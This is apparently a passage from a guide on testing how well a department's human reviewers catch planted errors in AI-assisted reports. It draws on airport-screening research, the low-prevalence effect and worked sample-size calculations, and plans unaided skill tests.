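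However, screeners found 79 per cent of the real items and a larger share of the projected threats. Some projections may be too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of images and judged about a third unrealistic. Reviewers who find 70 per cent of seeded errors may therefore find a smaller share of the real ones. The department can still use the scores to compare its teams if it gives them equally difficult errors.

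Hit rates at the European airport rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10 per cent of them a year. The department should write new errors for each round of testing.

Someone outside the team should plant the department's errors. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies, examined covert tests of airport screeners. Its *Aviation Security* reports that screeners at 40 airports did worse when an outside contractor ran the tests than when local staff did. Officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret.

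### Planting errors in a report

Seeded errors should resemble the mistakes the department fears. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) seeded financial briefs with figures from the wrong period, another company's figures and transposed digits to test an AI reviewer. The housing department could use rents from the wrong year or town, and reversed findings like the one from evaluation 17.

It should also plant omissions, such as by deleting a warning that an evaluation covered only one city. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions. If the department also uses an AI checker, it may need its human reviewers most for finding omissions.

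Reviewers should know that some reports contain planted errors, but not which ones. The organisers need a list of every change and must restore the correct text before a report leaves the department.

They should also count false alarms, the correct passages that reviewers flag as wrong. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure of how well people tell errors from correct work:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

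Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Suppose that after the department introduces the form, reviewers find 70 per cent of seeded errors instead of 60, but also flag 10 per cent of correct passages instead of 5:

Before: 0.253 + 1.645 = 1.90

After: 0.524 + 1.282 = 1.81

The reviewers have become more willing to object, but no better at recognising errors. The department might still welcome the extra queries, though it could probably have got them just by asking reviewers to raise more.

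Many people who check AI output find fewer than 60 per cent of planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of planted errors and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of correct ratings. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in patient messages drafted by AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for people who review the work of AI agents at leading AI companies, and reports that nobody has published one.

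### Why people miss rare errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly toward answering that no target was present, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't detectably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated. The shift was also larger when people were told after every image whether they had been right, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there had been no target.

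A second opinion may not help if everyone has the same bias. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined an experiment in which students classified blood cells. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51 per cent of the cancerous ones, and majority votes among seven students appeared to miss even more.

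Planted targets can reduce how often people miss rare targets, as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked people to find a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, adding trials with planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68 to 76 per cent. But when every planted target was a T, people got better only at finding Ts. Similarly, reviewers who see only planted typing errors might get better at finding those but still miss reversed findings.

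The benefit also has limits. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study in which bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection but raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images with known answers was no better than having a second person read each scan. Most of this research uses pictures, so its figures don't reliably show how often people miss errors in prose.

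Planting errors can itself make reviewers more alert, so every group in the trial should see the same number of planted errors. Otherwise, the department might credit the form with an improvement caused by the planting. The department should also spread the errors through each review session. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport screening, describes a study of TIP data in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

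### How many reviewers a trial needs

Suppose reviewers without the form find 60 per cent of seeded errors, and the department would adopt the form if it raised this to 70 per cent. The department accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the trial's power).

If each seeded error went to a different reviewer, the number of observations for each group would be:

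*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)²

*n* = 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01 = 353

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for the chosen significance level and power. The middle bracket measures how much results vary by chance when each error is either found or missed. The last term is the square of the difference the department wants to detect, so detecting a smaller difference takes a far larger trial. Detecting a rise from 60 to 65 per cent would take about 1,470 observations per group.

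In practice, each reviewer would see several seeded errors, say ten. A careful reviewer will find most of them and a careless one will miss most, so ten results from one person are less informative than results from ten people. If the correlation between one reviewer's results is 0.2, the department has to multiply the number of observations by:

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

That makes 353 × 2.8 = 988 observations, or about 99 reviewers in each group. Showing each reviewer 20 errors instead of ten would reduce the number of reviewers per group only to 85, because the extra results would come from the same people.

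Assigning whole teams further increases the number of reviewers needed, because colleagues pick up each other's habits. If teams have five reviewers and the correlation between teammates' average scores is 0.1, the number rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4. Each group then needs 139 reviewers, or 28 teams.

Few departments have that many. With ten reviewers in each group and no allowance for teams, the department could reliably detect only a rise from 60 to about 88 per cent, so the form might still be useful even if the trial found no difference. The department could join with others to run a larger trial, or have every reviewer work for a few months with the form and a few months without it, in random order. The second design compares each reviewer's results with and without the form, so differences in ability between reviewers don't affect the comparison. With the same assumptions,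 it would take only 29 reviewers in total, each seeing ten errors with the form and ten without. But it works only if habits learned with the form fade once reviewers stop using it. It is also unsuitable for measuring skill, because changes in skill during the first period carry over into the second.

### Scheduling unaided tests

To test reviewers' unaided skill, the department could have them check passages against the original evaluations with the AI switched off. Only some passages would contain a planted error. The department needs to run the test once before the rule starts, so that it can tell a later decline from a low starting point.

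A short test can't show much about one person's ability to detect errors. Gan and Gan calculate that even with 100 cases with errors and 100 without, a *d′* of 1.6 has a standard error of about 0.25. That test would take a reviewer 50 hours at 15 minutes a case. Fifty people could each do four cases in an hour, which would give a rough average for the group but too little data to rank its members.

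American airport screeners must pass an annual test to keep their jobs. After they complained that it caused needless anxiety, the Transportation Security Administration split it into quarterly parts in 2015 and allowed up to two practice runs before scoring the practical exercises. Pass rates rose, according to the Government Accountability Office, although easier conditions may account for some of the rise.

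The department could copy the quarterly schedule and the practice run. It should test everyone, in paid time and away from deadlines. It could randomly assign which set of cases each person gets first, so that a harder set doesn't look like a loss of skill. It should also tell people beforehand what will happen if they score low. American nuclear rules offer a reasonable model. A reactor operator who hasn't worked enough shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job alone. A reviewer with a low score could take a longer test and then work alongside a colleague for a while.

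### Signs that the rule is failing

People notice a form more when it is new, so the department should repeat its measurements after six months and again after a year. It can watch for problems between rounds.

If forty analysts all disclose their AI use with the sentence "AI assisted with drafting; the author reviewed all content", they are probably pasting it in. They may also have used AI in much the same way, so a manager should ask a few of them which passages they checked and how. If they can answer, the form needs different questions.

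If reported use falls while logged use stays the same, that suggests people have become less willing to disclose. Before sending reminders, the department should find out whether anyone has suffered for disclosing honestly. If reported and logged use both fall, people may have moved to private tools. The recorded exercise won't show that, but an anonymous survey might.

Reviewers may also take longer without finding more seeded errors. The department should first check that the latest errors weren't harder to find than the earlier ones. If they were equally hard, a more detailed label probably won't help.

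Falling scores on tests taken without AI are the most serious warning sign and the slowest to appear. The department should compare teams under the rule with teams still waiting for it. If scores fall only in teams under the rule, the department should suspend the rule and find out why. If scores fall equally in both groups, the rule is neither causing the decline nor preventing it, and the department should schedule practice without AI before the next round of tests.
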